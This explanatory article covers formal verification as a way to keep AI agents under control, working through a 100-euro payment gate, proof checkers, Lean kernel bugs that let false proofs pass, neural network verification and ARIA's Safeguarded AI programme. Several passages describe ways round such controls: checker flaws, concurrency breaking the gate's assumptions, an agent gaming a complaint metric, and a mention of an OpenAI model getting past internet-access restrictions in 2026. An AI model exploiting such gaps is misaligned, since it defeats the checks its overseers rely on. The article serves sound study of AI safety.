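- The *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification, provided that the world behaves as the model describes. Ideally it does so with a proof that others can check, but it may only give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

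Testing gives a weaker assurance than a proof, because it covers only the cases the testers try. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that experts examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof covers every case the world model allows, including those nobody thought of.

### A gate that pays at most 100 euros a day

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay bills, but every payment has to go through a small program, the gate. The gate keeps a running total, *s*, of what it has paid out that day, and resets it to zero at midnight. When the agent requests a payment of *a* euros, the gate makes the payment only if *a* is positive and *s* + *a* is at most 100. It then adds *a* to *s*.

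The specification is that the agent never spends more than 100 euros in a calendar day. The world model assumes that money leaves the account only through the gate, that the gate handles one request at a time and that its clock is right. The proof is short:

1. At midnight, s is 0.
2. If s is at most 100 before a request, it is at most 100 afterwards, because the gate either pays nothing or makes a payment that keeps the total within the limit.
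3. So s never exceeds 100, however many requests the agent makes.
4. Over 30 days, the agent can therefore spend at most 30 × 100 = 3,000 euros.

The limit holds whether the agent is brilliant, erratic or malicious, because the world model lets it request anything at any time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar approach to people. Since nobody can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, they suggest proving that a system is safe for every human behaviour in a broad set.

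The guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions, however. If the gate handled two requests at once, it could check both while s was 60 and pay 40 euros on each, bringing the day's spending to 140. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption that the gate handles one request at a time would be false.

Even when every assumption holds, the proof gives the exact largest possible loss but no information about whom the agent will pay or why, and almost none about what it will buy. The agent might spend nothing all month, or send 100 euros a day to a swindler. If we count only the daily totals in whole euros, the limit still allows 101^30, or about 10^60, different sequences of spending over a 30-day month.

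The passenger on the way to the airport predicted where the drive would end from the friend's goal and skill. Knowing the gate's limit is more like knowing that the car has fuel for only 50 kilometres. That rules out any destination farther away, whatever the driver wants, but doesn't show which nearer one the driver will choose.

A tighter specification makes the agent's behaviour more predictable. If the gate also allows payments only to three approved suppliers, an observer knows that any payment will go to one of them. A specification that allowed only one action at each moment would make the agent's behaviour completely predictable, but the company would have no use for the agent's judgment.

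### Why nobody has to trust the prover

The proof about the gate takes four lines, but proofs about large programs can be enormous. Finding such proofs is much harder than checking them, and the same is true of factoring. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 may mean trying 24 prime numbers in turn. Anyone who receives the answer, 89 × 97, can check it with one multiplication, without having to trust the person who supplied it.

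Finding a proof can be hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but a program of only 300 lines can check any proof in the formal system MetaMath, in time proportional to the proof's length. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to use this difference to control AI systems far more intelligent than people.

Skill at formal reasoning helps in the search for a proof. Suppose a proof takes 40 choices between two options, which gives 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. A prover that thinks of a useful intermediate statement at the halfway point can instead search for two proofs of 20 choices each, which have about 2.1 million combinations in total.

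In this scheme, an AI system may write a program and the proof that the program is safe, but not the proof checker. Even if the system were deceptive, a sound checker would reject an invalid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose chips that run only programs with a valid proof. An AI's mathematical strength could then make the programs it writes more predictable, even if the AI remained unpredictable.

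These guarantees depend on the proof checker, and checkers have bugs. In July 2026, the developers of Lean fixed two flaws in its kernel, either of which could make it accept a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Ramana Kumar used the other in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

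A flaw outside the kernel can have the same effect. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used such a flaw to get Lean to mark a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct.

Running several independently written checkers reduces the risk. Anthropic used two external checkers for its own, much longer proof of the theorem. A single false proof may still pass every checker by exploiting a different bug in each. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that Kumar demonstrated this with Lean's kernel and an outside checker called nanoda.

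According to Computer Things, a newsletter about software, bugs in the checker are much rarer than other causes of failure in verified programs. That may change if an AI prover looks for such bugs, though the developers can also use AI to look for them.

### Software that AI systems have proved correct

AI systems have made it much easier to verify software. In the DafnyBench benchmark, a model must restore missing hints that the verifier needs to check programs written in the language Dafny. The best system in the original study succeeded on about 68 per cent of the programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model in a later evaluation reached about 89 per cent, and that 96 per cent of the programs were solved by at least one model. However, DafnyBench supplies both the programs and their specifications.

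Writing both a program and its proof is harder than writing the proof alone. On one set of tasks that required both in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model succeeded on 76.4 per cent in Dafny but 30.7 per cent in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs.

Those models are now more than a year old. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) gave a software agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 the 318 theorems in a collection called reglang. The agent proved all of them, whereas earlier provers based on language models had proved barely one in eight. The surrounding software counted a proof only if the proof assistant's kernel accepted it.

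AI agents have also produced a verified version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing files. Its main theorem, which De Moura (2026) presents in *Lean*, is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the proofs so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then had the agent attack it with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs.

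The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, which is a very good result for this kind of software, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A tiny file with a huge stated size could crash it. The other was in the software that runs every Lean program, which the proofs assume to be correct.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

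The theorem about compression is also weaker than it sounds. A program that left files unchanged when "compressing" and "decompressing" them would satisfy it. The real program does make files smaller, but this theorem alone doesn't guarantee that.

The payment gate has a similar weakness. Its specification limits spending to 100 euros per calendar day, so the agent can spend 100 euros just before midnight and another 100 just after. The proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a limit of 100 euros in any 24 hours, which the company may have wanted.

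This can happen in important software. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports an error in a verified cryptographic library from Cryspen. The specification contained a wrong rounding constant, so a proof that the code matched it would not have revealed the mistake. Symbolic Software was in a dispute with Cryspen, but this type of error is well known.

The problem is smaller when an existing program can serve as the specification. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is translating a program into another language, where the proof has to show that both versions do the same thing. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) found that AI agents could rewrite programs to run faster and prove the new versions correct. But if the old program has a mistake, an equivalent new one will have it too.

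### Proofs about neural networks

The gate is a few lines of ordinary code, whereas a language model consists of billions of learned numbers. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, but mostly narrow ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly contest between programs that try to prove such properties. In a typical task, the program is given a network that classifies images, one image and a small number ε. It has to prove that no change of up to ε per pixel alters the network's answer, or find one that does.

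One method calculates the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the final range for "cat" lies entirely above the ranges for all other outputs, the network will output "cat" for every permitted change to the image.

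The ranges often become too wide to prove anything. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a program that treats the two x's as unrelated computes a range of −1 to 1. Better programs track some of the relations between values and split the problem into cases, but each split can double the number of cases, so 40 splits can produce about a trillion.

A successful proof about how a neural network handles one photograph of a cat doesn't guarantee the right answer for the next photograph. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The 2025 contest in neural network verification had 25 sets of tasks, and entrants lost 150 points for a wrong verdict and earned 10 for a right one.

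Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify easily. They propose using neural networks to discover methods, then turning those methods into ordinary code and verifying the code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes doing this with a small network that had learned to add. A program extracted the network's method as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the method works for all numbers. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and nobody has done anything similar for a model that can write software or give legal advice.

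Another objection is commercial. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk, welcomes verified software but argues that using verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. The gate avoids both problems by limiting what the network can do while leaving it unverified, but this gives a much weaker guarantee.

### When the world model is wrong

Dickson (2024) makes the most detailed objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the software fail on the lander that delivered the Perseverance rover to Mars. But about half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, about 40 per cent of missions would still fail with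 perfect software.

Dickson also discusses a proposed machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. To predict how a new virus would affect people, the machine's designers would have to simulate years of the virus's effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

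A reader objects on the same page that the advocates had also proposed something much narrower, a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This is more realistic because it doesn't require simulating a human body. But like the 100-euro limit, it is only a bound, and it would not rule out the machine making a dangerous virus that nobody had listed.

Dickson's last objection applies even to a perfect proof. A buyer can check that the proof is valid, but also has to know that the machine in front of them matches the one the proof describes, with no faulty parts or hidden changes. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine.

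Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general worry about inaccurate models by arguing that any safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. They also propose including uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

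Suppose the agent has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of finding a way to pay without the gate. The probability that the spending limit holds is then at least 0.999^30, or about 97 per cent, for 30 days, but only about 69 per cent for a year. The company has to estimate this daily chance, ε, from experience, and an agent that actively looks for a way around the gate may make an old estimate worthless. This is a practical concern, as the OpenAI model that got past restrictions on its internet access in 2026 shows.

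Explicit assumptions are still useful because people can monitor them. The company could compare the bank's records with the gate's every night and freeze the account if they differed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for self-driving cars, which would switch to a simpler backup system when conditions no longer matched the world model.

Tegmark and Omohundro make the more ambitious argument that, because a computer has a finite number of states, there must be some way to make it unsafe if no proof of its safety exists, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that people can obtain them. The shortest proof may be too long to find, and the description of the computer used in the proof may omit something that an attacker can use.

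### Defining harm

"At most 100 euros a day" is easy to specify, but "no harmful payments" is very hard. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague term, because people disagree in borderline cases about whether someone was harmed. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can also depend on many facts about the person who receives it.

A company could instead count a payment as bad if the customer complains within 30 days, which is easier to measure. This might identify most bad payments in ordinary use. But an agent under strong pressure to avoid complaints could make its bad payments from the accounts of customers who never check their statements. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

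More capable systems make the problem worse because they are better at finding such loopholes. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that AI could also help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases that one proposed version allows and another forbids. People would still have to decide whether to allow those cases.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has tried to put these ideas into practice in a programme called Safeguarded AI.

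Dalrymple originally led it. The 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research because AI was improving so quickly. The programme's leaders expected many of the abilities they had meant to develop to arrive without their help. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that let many AI agents build and check formal models and proofs.

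The revised plan mostly describes what the programme hopes to demonstrate by the end of 2027, beginning with cybersecurity. Its main precedent is an older American programme, HACMS, in which verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by security experts. As the tools improve, the programme plans to move on to energy grids, medical devices and other systems that interact with the physical world.

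Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore also funding ways for people to write and examine these, with AI systems pointing out hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. It sees an open problem in how the people affected by a system should decide which risks its specification may allow.
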